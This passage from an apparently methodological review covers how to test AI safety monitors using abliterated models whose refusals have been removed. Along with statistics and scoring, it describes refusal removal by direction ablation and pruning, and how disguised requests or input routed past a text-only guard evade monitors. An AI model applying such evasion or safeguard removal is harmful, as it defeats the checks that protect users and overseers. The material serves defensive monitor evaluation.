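Judges also differ in what they count as harmful. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* when they tested deliberately damaged models with prompts containing hundreds of harmful example exchanges. A keyword judge counted garbled text as a successful attack because it contained no refusal. Llama Guard 3 could detect harmful content, but did not distinguish an answer to the request from material the model had copied from the prompt. The team relied instead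 on StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores replies from 0 to 1 by whether they comply and how specific and relevant their information is.

This disagreement carries over to any monitor score that uses the labels. Suppose an abliterated model answers 1,000 harmful requests. A broad judge labels 750 of the replies harmful, and a narrow judge labels only 400 of those 750 harmful. Two monitors then read the replies, with these invented results:

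| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the 400 that both judges call harmful | 360 | 320 |
| Flagged, of the 350 that only the broad judge calls harmful | 175 | 300 |
| Recall according to the narrow judge | 90% | 80% |
| Recall according to the broad judge | 71% | 83% |

Monitor A performs better than the other monitor according to the narrow judge but worse according to the broad one, although neither monitor has changed. Monitor A misses either 40 or 215 harmful replies, depending on the judge.

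The problem is worse if the same model serves as both judge and monitor. Young used WildGuard and Qwen3Guard as judges, and both are among the monitors Karne compared. If WildGuard labels replies as harmful or harmless and then monitors those same replies, its verdicts will match its own labels, and it will appear to catch nearly everything.

### What the model can still do

An abliterated model is a useful stand-in for a dangerous one only if it still knows what the original knew. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, provide software that tests models for this before and after someone removes their safeguards. Ideally, they would ask dangerous questions and have experts check the answers. They know of no such test set, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they measure willingness and knowledge separately and multiply them:

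$$E = A \times C, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{edited}} - E_{\text{original}}$$

$A$ is the model's accuracy on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity related to weapons and attacks. The questions are mostly harmless. The software takes whichever option the model gives the highest probability, so it can get an answer even from a model that would have refused. $C$ is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers, according to StrongREJECT. The team generated these 1,111 questions, which cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

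On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but raised compliance from below 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. If both the smallest and the largest model complied 95% of the time, $E$ would be 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. The gap therefore grows with model size mainly because larger models are more accurate. The trend was the same for Qwen 2.5 models.

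The toolkit also scores how well models answer 100 harmless trivia questions. Models modified by direction ablation did about as well as the originals. Fine-tuned models usually scored 10 to 30 points lower, though larger models lost less. This is a good reason to prefer abliteration to fine-tuning for a monitor test, at least up to 70 billion parameters. The team could not ablate the 405-billion-parameter model on its hardware.

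$E$ is only a rough measure of danger. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on questions with four options, so a fully compliant model with no relevant knowledge would still score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones, in which case $E$ overstates the risk.

The team used Llama Guard to filter the dangerous questions, discarding any that it classified as safe. Reusing the remaining questions to test the same guard model as a monitor would therefore give a recall close to 100%.

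Young's results also suggest that most edits do little damage to general ability. Average scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points across the 42 models. Individual scores sometimes fell further; an edited OLMo 2 dropped 13 points on one coding test.

None of these tests measures whether a model still understands harm. Orgad and colleagues studied this using pruning, which sets individual weights to zero, rather than direction ablation. After heavy pruning removed its refusals, Qwen2.5-14B wrote fluent but mistaken explanations of why requests were harmful. It objected to pirating software because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous, and to cyberattacks because they are expensive. After a lighter kind of pruning, which removed about 2,600 times fewer weights, models asked to explain the danger in a request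 tended to carry out the request instead.

Pruning refusals also made models worse at recognising harmful requests. Llama flagged more harmless requests, while Qwen missed more harmful ones. Direction ablation may not have the same effects, since the experiment only covered pruning, but the results are a reason not to use an edited model as a judge. Similar damage could also affect activation probes.

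The main experiment in the same study instead removed the ability to write harmful replies. Orgad and colleagues looked for weights that matter for harmful replies but not for ordinary tasks, and pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters. They then tried to force harmful replies by removing the model's refusals and writing the first words of its answer. With these methods, Llama 3.1 8B's StrongREJECT score on one set of requests was 0.79 before pruning and about 0.14 after. Pruning lowered its score on a trivia test by no more than 5 points. Many of the pruned models' replies were repetitive nonsense.

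The weights the team found using one type of harm, such as malware, also affected other types, such as hate speech. Yet the pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. A model can therefore stop refusing requests and do well on trivia, but still be unable to write a harmful answer. A reply monitor tested on such a model would have almost no harmful answers to catch.

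### Checks to report before a monitor test

Testers can find most of these problems by running the original and edited models without a monitor on the prompts they plan to use in the test. They should report how often each model refuses, with separate figures for each harmful topic and for harmless prompts. The system prompt, length limit and reasoning mode should match those in the monitor test. Young collected one reply per prompt with reasoning switched off, so his refusal rates may not hold when the same models reason first.

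The report should also identify the original model and the kind of edit, since the same model can refuse 1% or 90% of harmful prompts depending on the edit. To support a claim about how well a model resists abliteration, Young recommends at least two methods, two runs of each, and prompts from more than one source. A monitor test may need only one edited model, but the tester should then not assume that abliterated models in general behave the same way.

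At least two judges other than the monitor under test should label the replies. Young suggests that people then check about 100 replies on which the judges disagree and 50 on which they agree. If a judge is wrong on about 10% of the disputed replies, a sample of 100 estimates that rate to within about 6 percentage points. Checking replies on which the judges agree can reveal mistakes they share.

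To check for lost ability, testers should report both models' scores on general tests and on a knowledge test in the area of harm they are studying. A common shortcut is to measure how much the edit changes the first token of replies to harmless prompts. In Young's data, this measure had almost no correlation with lost ability, but comparing whole replies worked somewhat better. Someone who knows the subject should also read a sample of the harmful replies, because a fluent answer can still be wrong or useless.

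## Why put a monitor in front of a model that does not refuse?

Preparing and checking an abliterated model takes work. Testers do it mainly because an ordinary model's refusals hide what the monitor contributes. An invented example with 100 harmful requests shows how much they can hide.

### The attribution problem

Suppose a model with no monitor refuses 95 of 100 requests and answers 5. A monitor that reads only prompts flags 60 of the same requests, including 2 of the 5 the model would answer.

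| | Monitor flags | Monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would refuse | 58 | 37 | 95 |
| Model would answer | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Together, the model and the monitor stop 97 of the 100 requests. If the same monitor is put in front of a model that answers everything, it still flags 60 requests, but the other 40 get through.

A company can accurately report that its product stops 97% of harmful requests when the model alone stops 95% and the monitor adds only 2 percentage points. The monitor's own recall could be anywhere from 2% to 97%. Out of 100 harmful requests, it might flag only 2 that the model doesn't refuse, or those 2 and all 95 that the model refuses. The system would stop 97 requests in either case.

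A short formula shows why. Let $a$ be the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and $R_a$ the monitor's recall on those requests. The share that the system stops is

$$S = 1 - a(1 - R_a)$$

In the example, $S = 1 - 0.05 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.97$. With $a = 0.05$, $S$ lies between 0.95 and 1 however good or bad the monitor is. If the model answers everything, $a = 1$ and $S$ is the monitor's overall recall, 0.60.

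The monitor's recall on the requests that the original model answered is 2 out of 5, or 40%. This is different from the 60%, which describes the monitor, and the 97%, which describes the product. Recall on answered requests matters because, as Karne points out, catching a request that the model would refuse anyway adds nothing. A test on an abliterated model can't measure this recall, because it doesn't show which requests the original model would have answered.

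### How much of the refusing does the monitor do?

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the guard share, the fraction of a system's refusals that the monitor produces. It used ordinary open-weight models that still refuse, not abliterated ones.

Because a blocked request never reaches the model, no request can count as both a block and a model refusal. The team counted blocks by searching the stored replies for an exact copy of the monitor's fixed refusal. A language model acting as a judge then counted the refusals among the remaining replies. The guard share is

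$$\text{guard share} = \frac{\text{guard blocks}}{\text{guard blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

The main comparison put one guard model, WildGuard, in front of two models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. The team disguised harmful requests in two ways and sent 100 prompts for each combination of model and disguise. In another condition, the request reached the model through a part of the input that WildGuard does not read.

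| Text that the guard read | Guard blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Guard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler, with the request elsewhere in the input | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the model received it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the 0% condition, the guard had nothing harmful to read. It also passed all 200 harmless inputs sent in the same way, so its verdict was the same whatever the request contained. The system's overall refusal rate gave little sign of this. On InternVL3-8B, the system refused 100 of 100 requests with a guard that covered the whole input and 91 of 100 with a text-only guard. The first guard produced 99 of the refusals in its system, and the second produced none.

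The 99% condition could not occur in a real product, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send the plain version. But a tester can create it by accident. Test sets may store both versions side by side, and the software that Zhang and colleagues examined had a single prompt field, with no way to tell the two apart. They found the same kind of risk in other released test code, but they found no other published result that had been inflated by it. Abliterating the protected model would not correct this mistake. The guard would still block 98 of 100 requests, and the tester might report that as a clean measurement of its recall.

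Only the 41–45% condition tests the guard on the text that a deployed monitor would receive. Even in that condition, guard share does not measure how much harm the guard prevented. Without a guard, the two models gave harmful answers to 39% to 60% of the disguised requests. Adding the guard lowered those rates by 9 to 20 percentage points, although it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests. Roughly a third to two-thirds of the blocks therefore prevented a harmful answer, and most of the others stopped requests that would have failed anyway.

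The same problem is more severe in the invented example. The monitor acts first and produces 60 of the 97 refusals, a guard share of 62%, but removing it would let only 2 more requests through. Measuring what a monitor adds therefore also requires running the model without it.

Zhang and colleagues devised the guard-share analysis after collecting their first data, which could have led them to choose a favorable comparison. They then registered their predictions and tested them on 20 new sets of results, and the predictions held. The exact percentages still depend on the guard, the models and the disguises.

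### Too few harmful replies to measure

A model that refuses most requests also gives the tester few harmful replies. In the 100-request example, the monitor catches 2 of the 5 answered requests, a recall of 40% with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85%.

To estimate a monitor's recall to within a margin $m$, a tester needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

harmful replies, where $p$ is the true recall. In the least favourable case, $p = 0.5$, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 384 replies. A model that answers 5% of harmful requests would need about 7,700 requests to produce them. Young's edited models gave harmful replies to about half of their prompts, so around 750 requests would be enough.

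When a model refuses most harmful requests on its own, the rate of harmful answers may differ little between a guard that blocks nearly every request and one that blocks none. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, refused most of a set of undisguised requests without a guard. It gave harmful answers to only 6% of them when they arrived through the part of the input that text-only guards do not read. A text-only guard blocked none of the 100 requests, and the rate with that guard was 4%. A guard that covered the whole input blocked 99 of them, and the rate fell to 0%.

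Pixtral-12B answered these requests much more readily. Its rate of harmful answers was 60% with no guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that covered the whole input. Pixtral was not abliterated for the test, so a tester can sometimes reveal differences between guards by choosing an ordinary model that seldom refuses.

The scarcity of harmful replies matters most for reply monitors and for tests that count harmful outcomes. A prompt monitor classifies all 100 requests whether or not the model refuses them, so refusals do not lower its overall recall.

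Models that seldom refuse are also useful for writing test material in advance. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark for monitors, found few genuinely harmful replies in existing collections. The team had an uncensored model write 1,000 harmful replies and 300 harmless ones. One author checked 200 of the harmful pairs for coherence, category and explicit harmful content, but the team did not check whether the dangerous information was correct.

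A monitor can score too well when a related model wrote the test prompts. In the benchmark's first run, a small Mistral model acting as a monitor scored about 97%, well ahead of the others. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of the prompts, and the team suspected that the monitor was detecting statistical patterns common to both models. After a model from outside the comparison paraphrased the 380 synthetic harmful prompts, the Mistral monitor's score fell to 94%, while the other scores barely changed. The same bias could arise if testers placed a Qwen-based guard in front of an abliterated Qwen model, so the guard and the protected model should preferably come from different families.

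### Standing in for refusals that have failed

Refusals sometimes fail, and a monitor is supposed to help when they do. An abliterated model lets testers study that situation without first finding an attack that defeats the original model. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post about the benchmark that preceded BELLS-O, cites a public leaderboard on which attackers eventually drew harmful replies from every model for every kind of behaviour tested, usually in fewer than 50 steps.

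The argument is sound for a fixed set of prompts and a monitor that reads only prompts. The monitor in the example misses 40 requests, so users can get answers to at most 40, whichever model is behind it. A model that answers everything reaches this limit, so testing with one measures it directly.

The limit applies only to those 100 prompts, and an attacker can send different ones. People usually defeat a model's refusals by changing the request, and the same change can make the request harder for the monitor to recognise. Abliteration removes refusals without changing the request. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard blocked all 100 requests in a set sent as plain text, but only 28 to 30 per 100 in the tests with disguised requests. A test that sends only plain requests to an abliterated model would miss that weakness.

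The invented example shows the same thing. The monitor catches 60% of all the requests but only 40% of those that the original model would answer, so the "worst-case" test gives the monitor the higher score. The test is a worst case for the number of harmful answers that get through (40 instead of 3), but not for the monitor's accuracy. To examine both failures together, testers need to send disguised requests to the abliterated model as well.

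Some edited models still refuse most harmful requests, so they are not a worst case. Agnihotri and colleagues found one such model. They recommend testing with edits like abliteration alongside standard red-teaming, in which testers try to get a system to behave harmfully.

When a company hosts an uncensored model that does not refuse harmful requests, it relies mainly on its monitor to keep those requests from being answered. Testing the monitor on that same model therefore approximates how the product behaves.

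### Access to helpful-only models

A developer can avoid abliteration by testing its monitor on a helpful-only version of its own model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside evaluators could estimate how much protection a developer's classifiers provide if they can query a helpful-only model and turn the classifiers off.

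Few outsiders can do this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to leading systems, and that evaluators can often only send prompts and read replies. Even those who get early access may have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

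Government institutes have had some of the best access. The UK AI Security Institute worked with helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent when it tested their biosecurity safeguards, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also gave UK and US government researchers access to classifiers and training data. But these arrangements are voluntary (AI Security Institute, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*), and a developer can narrow them. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. It reportedly did not give the UK institute access (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), though it was working to widen access (eWeek, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

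Charnock and colleagues give two reasons for developers to be cautious. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and leaked findings about a classifier's weaknesses would help attackers. The researchers think technical controls, contracts and supervised access could manage most of these risks.

An abliterated model replaces only part of what outside researchers lack, because they usually can't get the developer's monitor either. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) wanted to compare monitors across the market in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, but they had no access to the in-house systems of companies such as Anthropic. An outsider with an abliterated Llama and a public guard model can learn a good deal about that guard model, but not how well Anthropic's own classifiers work.

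### A parallel from constitutional AI

Researchers have used abliterated models for a similar reason in work on constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. In its first stage, a model writes a reply, criticises it against written principles, and revises it. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested whether this process works in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ordinary versions of these models already had safety training, which might have made the final reply harmless even if the self-criticism did little. The researchers used abliterated versions to separate the effect of the self-criticism from that of the safety training.

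Four models received the same 90 HarmBench requests, 15 from each of six categories of harm. HarmBench's classifier then judged the first and revised replies to each request.

| Original model | Harmful first replies | Harmful revised replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.7% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.9% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.1% | 56.7% |

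The abliterated models produced plenty of harmful replies for the revision step to correct, which ordinary models might not have done. Self-criticism removed between 30% and 81% of these replies, with the smallest improvement on Qwen.

The separation was incomplete, however. More than half of the DeepSeek model's first replies were harmless, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned "the ethical boundaries set by my programming", so some of its earlier safety training had evidently survived. Qwen often failed to recognise harm when criticising its own replies. Chacón Menke and Tan suspect that either the edit or some feature of the original model was responsible, but they did not run the unedited models through the same process, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

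Any damage that abliteration does to a model's understanding of harm is a bigger problem for self-criticism than for an external monitor. In constitutional AI, the edited model also judges its own replies, so the damage affects the result directly. A separate guard model avoids this problem because the edit does not change its weights.

### Alternatives to an abliterated model

Testers can often answer their question about a monitor without editing a model. Applied to the 100-request example, the methods give different information:

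| Method | Result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled prompts with no model | 60 flagged | Which requests the product's model would answer |
| Ordinary model, with blocks counted separately | 60 blocks, 37 model refusals, 3 answers | What the model would do with the 60 blocked requests |
| Helpful-only model | 60 blocks, 40 answers | Which requests the finished model would answer |
| Abliterated model | 60 blocks, 40 answers if no refusals survive | Which requests the original model would answer, and what else the edit changed |

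These figures are based on the assumption that the helpful-only model answers every request. In practice, it might not understand some requests or might lack the knowledge to answer them.

#### Labelled prompts and replies

The simplest method is to give the monitor a set of labelled prompts and count its mistakes. Mariaccia and colleagues did this in BELLS, which has 990 direct prompts, divided equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 variants that use jailbreak techniques. No protected model takes part. The benchmark combines recall on direct harmful prompts, recall on disguised harmful prompts and the false positive rate (FPR) on harmless ones:

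$$\text{BELLS score} = 0.25\,R_{\text{direct}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{disguised}} + 0.5\,(1 - \text{FPR})$$

The researchers simply asked GPT-4 to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. It had a recall of about 87% on both kinds of harmful prompt and a false positive rate of 1.5%. Its combined score of 0.926 was the highest in the comparison, and the best of the five specialised products scored 0.820. But the combined score can hide serious weaknesses. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 0.5, and the product LLM Guard scored 0.70 despite missing nearly every direct harmful request.

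In BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues report the measures separately for 33 monitors, including many newer guard models. Qwen3Guard flagged 94.9% of the harmful direct prompts and none of the 300 harmless ones, though its true false positive rate could still be up to about 1%. This time, specialised guards matched the best general-purpose models on plain requests and replies. They did much worse on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than a quarter of these on average.

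BELLS-O leaves out attacks tuned against a particular model. Waibl and colleagues argue that a monitor should block a dangerous attempt whether or not it would work on a given model, and that if prompts are tuned to one model, the monitor's score partly reflects that model's weaknesses. This is a good argument for keeping the protected model out of a general comparison of monitors.

Labelled prompts are enough to measure the overall recall of a monitor that reads only the prompt, so this test doesn't need an ablated model. Labelled replies can be enough for a monitor that reads replies, as long as they resemble what the product's model would write. But a test without a model can't measure how many harmful answers a complete system would let through.

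Testers also can't assume that a model refuses every prompt it would classify as harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models to classify prompts and, separately, to respond to them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour conflicted with its classification on about 30% of the prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than 50%. In some of these cases the model refused a prompt it had classified as harmless, but in many it answered one it had classified as harmful.

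#### Separate counts on an ordinary model

A company that wants to know what a monitor adds to its product should test the monitor with the model that the product uses. The answer depends on which requests that model already refuses, and abliteration would remove those refusals. The company can count the monitor's blocks and the model's refusals separately, as Zhang and colleagues did. It can often do this with replies it has already stored.

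The company can learn even more by running the monitor and the model independently on every request. This shows what the model would have done with the 60 requests that the monitor blocks, which fills in every cell of the table at the start of this section. One set of prompts then gives the company the monitor's overall recall, its recall on answered requests and the system's score. Abliteration adds little unless the model answers too few requests to give a useful estimate or the monitor needs harmful replies to read.

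This method requires control of the system. Someone testing a live product from outside doesn't know the exact text of its fixed refusal, so they have to use clues such as response times and wording to infer whether the monitor or the model declined.

#### Helpful-only models

For a developer testing its own reply monitor, a helpful-only model is usually a better choice than an abliterated one. It can write new harmful replies with much the same knowledge as the finished model and without the side effects of an edit. An evaluator with the access that Charnock and colleagues describe does not need ablation either, because it can compare results with the classifiers on and off.

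A helpful-only model can still differ from the product because the two were trained differently. Its replies may contain fewer warnings, and its activations may differ in ways that affect a probe. Developers can check for this by comparing the two versions on requests that both answer. Outside researchers seldom have access to a helpful-only version, and they are most likely to need an abliterated model when they want to test a reply monitor on newly written answers.

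## How is such a test run and scored?

A full test runs the original and abliterated models on the same harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the monitor. Two recent experiments, one on an abliterated model and one on an ordinary model, each ran only some of these four conditions.

### The four conditions

The 100 requests in the previous section's example are the harmful half of the test. Suppose the testers also send 100 harmless requests. The original model refuses 3 of them, the monitor flags 4 (including 1 that the original model refused), and the abliterated model answers all 100.

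| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5 | 97 |
| Original model with monitor | 3 | 94 |
| Abliterated model | 100 | 100 |
| Abliterated model with monitor | 40 | 96 |

Comparing the two rows without a monitor shows what the edit did. Agnihotri and colleagues ran only these two conditions, on ten pairs of models. If the abliterated model had answered only 50 harmful requests, half the "blocked" requests in the last row might have failed even without the monitor.

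With the abliterated model, the monitor prevents 60 harmful answers and 4 harmless ones. With the original model, it prevents 2 harmful answers and 3 harmless ones. The monitor's benefit relative to the harmless answers it prevents is much greater with the abliterated model, which is a good reason to publish both sets of results.

A monitor that reads only text doesn't change what the model would write, so testers don't need a separate run for each of the four conditions. They can collect replies from each model once, have the monitor score every request and reply, and calculate the results for each condition from the stored data. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, did this with a single protected model. They stored one reply to each of 970 prompts, scored all the prompts and the 774 replies that were not refusals, and calculated what three setups would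 have delivered to the user. They also used the stored scores to try many thresholds without running the model again.

A single reply can understate what a model will do, because chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness. Karne drew eight replies to each request and counted the request as answered if at least one of them complied. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, at least one of eight replies will comply 57% of the time ($1 - 0.9^8$). Users can retry too, so the higher figure is closer to the real risk. But the answer rate then depends on the number of tries, so a report has to state that number.

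### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

Testers should set the monitor's threshold before they look at its results on harmful requests. They run the monitor on a large sample of harmless prompts, sort the scores, and choose the threshold that flags the share they are willing to accept. If $s(x_i)$ is the score of harmless prompt $i$ out of $N$, a 1% target means choosing the lowest threshold $\tau$ for which

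$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s(x_i) \ge \tau] \le 0.01$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a flagged prompt and 0 for any other. With 10,000 prompts, the threshold sits at about the 100th-highest score. Karne then kept it fixed for every harmful request. He also reset the thresholds on a second collection of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M, to check that his results did not depend on the first.

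The harmless sample has to be large because only its highest scores determine the threshold. If 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts score above the threshold, the false positive rate on new prompts from the same source is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. With only 100 harmless prompts, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate depends on a single prompt.

The sample of harmless prompts should also resemble the product's traffic. Karne's came from ordinary chatbot conversations. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used the safe half of XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how best to choke an opponent in judo. A monitor is likely to flag far more of these questions than of ordinary conversations, so the result is useful but doesn't estimate how often the monitor would interrupt an ordinary user.

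A guard model's accuracy also depends on the instructions that come with each prompt. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested five guard models with seven instruction templates each. Accuracy on the same prompts varied by only 1 percentage point for Qwen3Guard, but ranged from 49% to 69% for Google's ShieldGemma-2B. Testers should therefore fix the template when they fix the threshold, and report both.

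### Counting outcomes and checking the judge

Cognetti and Krishnamachari assigned each request exactly one of four outcomes: the system answered it, the model refused it, the monitor blocked the prompt, or the monitor blocked the reply. The four counts add up to the number of requests, so the monitor gets no credit for the model's refusals.

Some requests fit none of these categories because the monitor gives no verdict. In Young's 2025 evaluation, two guard models replied to some prompts as a chatbot would instead of labelling them. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%, and some of those responses contained the harmful content the guard was supposed to detect. A working system has to either block or pass such a request, and recall can change by several points depending on which the tester assumes.

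A reply that counts as an answer is not necessarily harmful. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted any non-empty reply that contained none of 14 refusal phrases as an answer. One of them then read a random sample of 40 replies to harmful requests and found that 34 were harmful. The true share could plausibly be between 71% and 93%. The phrase search also counted an answer as a refusal. It recorded only three refusals of harmless questions, and one of these was a good answer about pineapples joining political parties.

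Most tests are too large for people to read every reply, so researchers have a language model label the replies and check its labels against a sample of human ones. In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.98 with the human counts, compared with 0.79 for the open-weight model GLM-4 and 0.75 for a search for stock phrases.

That check can miss a judge's mistakes because the correlations compare only totals for each model. A judge that mistook one refusal for an answer and one answer for a refusal in every model would still get a correlation of 1. The 200 replies that people labelled also came from only ten prompts. It is safer to compare labels reply by reply, over many prompts, and to include many replies from the abliterated model, where refusals and answers are harder to tell apart. Karne used three labels (complied, refused and deflected) and had two people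 independently confirm that the labels were accurate.

### The Falcon3-1B project

In the forum post *Refusal-Direction Abliteration in Falcon3-1B-Instruct*, Palani (2026) describes a monitor built to run in front of an abliterated model. The protected model is a chat model with about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Palani estimated its refusal direction from 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts and removed that direction while the model ran, without changing the weights. The test used another 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with a small Gemma model as the judge.

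The original model refused 98 of the 100 harmful test prompts. The abliterated version answered 94 of them, along with 99 of the 100 harmless ones, so the edit worked well and did no obvious damage to ordinary use.

The monitor has two stages and follows the design of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++. Both stages run on a separate, unedited copy of Falcon3-1B, because Palani fitted the first stage to the model's normal activations.

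The first stage is an activation probe. It reads the unedited copy's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before a reply would begin. At that point the model has produced 38,912 numbers across its layers, and the probe uses 36 of them. Palani chose these by calculating Cohen's $d$ for each number in the last six layers:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean for harmful prompts} - \text{mean for harmless prompts}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

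A number with $d = 2$ is typically two standard deviations higher on harmful prompts, and $d = -2$ means two lower. In each layer, the probe keeps the three numbers with the highest $d$ and the three with the lowest. It then measures how closely the resulting 36 numbers for a new prompt match a stored pattern. This takes one pass through the model, without generating any text. The probe classified 199 of the 200 test prompts correctly (99.5%), and a version that used all 38,912 numbers had the same accuracy.

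Suspicious prompts go to the second stage, where the unedited copy sees a few worked examples and writes a verdict of block or pass. If the copy refuses to give a verdict, the system treats the refusal as a block. Palani does not report how many blocks came from refusals, which matters because the same model refused 98 of the 100 prompts without any monitor. Some of the monitor's blocks may therefore be the same refusals, recorded as blocks.

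Together, the two stages blocked 99 of the 100 harmful prompts. Palani also reports that the monitor took about 60% less time than the original model took to write its refusals, mainly because most prompts needed only the first stage. The time saved would differ on real traffic, where far fewer than half of the prompts are harmful.

Palani tested the original model alone, the abliterated model alone, and the abliterated model screened by the monitor, but not the fourth condition, the original model with the monitor. The original model answered 2 harmful prompts and the monitor missed 1, so the original model with the monitor would have answered 1 or none. The monitor's recall on answered requests is therefore 50% or 100%, and two requests are far too few to tell which figure is closer to its true recall.

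Palani ran the monitor on all 100 harmless prompts, but the post doesn't give the block rate for them. This is a serious gap, though we can estimate an upper limit. If the second stage checks only prompts that the first stage flags, the monitor can't block more harmless prompts than the first stage flags. The first stage made one mistake on the 200 test prompts, so the monitor should have blocked at most one harmless prompt, assuming Palani used the same threshold in both tests.

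Palani chose that threshold to give the highest accuracy on equal numbers of harmful and harmless training prompts. This counts false alarms and misses equally and assumes that half of all requests are harmful. A company with mostly innocent users would probably choose a threshold that flags fewer requests, which would also catch fewer harmful ones.

### How much 99 out of 100 proves

A block rate from 100 prompts is only an estimate of the rate on all similar prompts. The usual margin of error, $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, works badly near 0% and 100%. For 99 out of 100 it gives a range of about 97% to 101%, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed share $p$ in a sample of $n$, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs between

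$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, the interval is 94.6% to 99.8%, so anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4% of harmful prompts could get through, a thirtyfold difference. If the monitor blocks one of 100 harmless prompts, the interval for the share it wrongly blocks is also 0.2% to 5.4%, which is too wide to establish whether it meets even a 1% target.

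Palani describes the monitor as more accurate than the original model's refusals, on the strength of 99 blocks against 98 refusals. Because both figures come from the same prompts, the right comparison looks only at prompts on which the two disagree. McNemar's test, which Young used in 2025 to compare guard models, does this with

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of harmful prompts that the monitor blocked and the model answered, and $c$ is the number that the monitor missed and the model refused. If the monitor's one miss was also one of the model's two answers, $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 0. Otherwise, $b$ is 2 and $c$ is 1. The statistic is 1 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, both below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. An exact version of the test is better for numbers this small, but it leads to the same conclusion. If the true rates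 were 98% and 99%, a comparison on two separate sets of prompts would need about 2,300 prompts in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Testers also need many harmless prompts, because acceptable false positive rates are low. If a monitor flags none of $n$ harmless prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is about $3/n$. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs a run of about 3,000 harmless prompts in which the monitor flags none.

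Extra versions of the same request add less information than new requests. Karne wrote each of his 647 harmful requests at three levels of directness, giving 1,941 prompts. A monitor that misses one version of a request is more likely to miss the others, so treating all 1,941 prompts as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow. He instead used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing a random sample from the 647 requests, with repeats allowed and all versions of a request kept together. He recalculated the result for each sample and took the middle 95% of the values as the interval.

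Confidence intervals don't account for differences between a test and real use. The test prompts came from the same two public collections as the training prompts, separated only by a check that no prompt appeared twice, although Palani calls them "out-of-distribution". The 99% figure therefore describes prompts very similar to those the monitor was built on. Nobody checked the Gemma judge against human labels, and a judge that mistook vague replies for answers would inflate the 94. Palani tested only one small model and no prompts designed to evade the probe. Palani acknowledges all of these limits except the similarity between the test and training prompts. One person's forum report shows that the setup can work on plain requests, but the 99% should not be assumed to hold for larger models or determined attackers.

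### The Jev study

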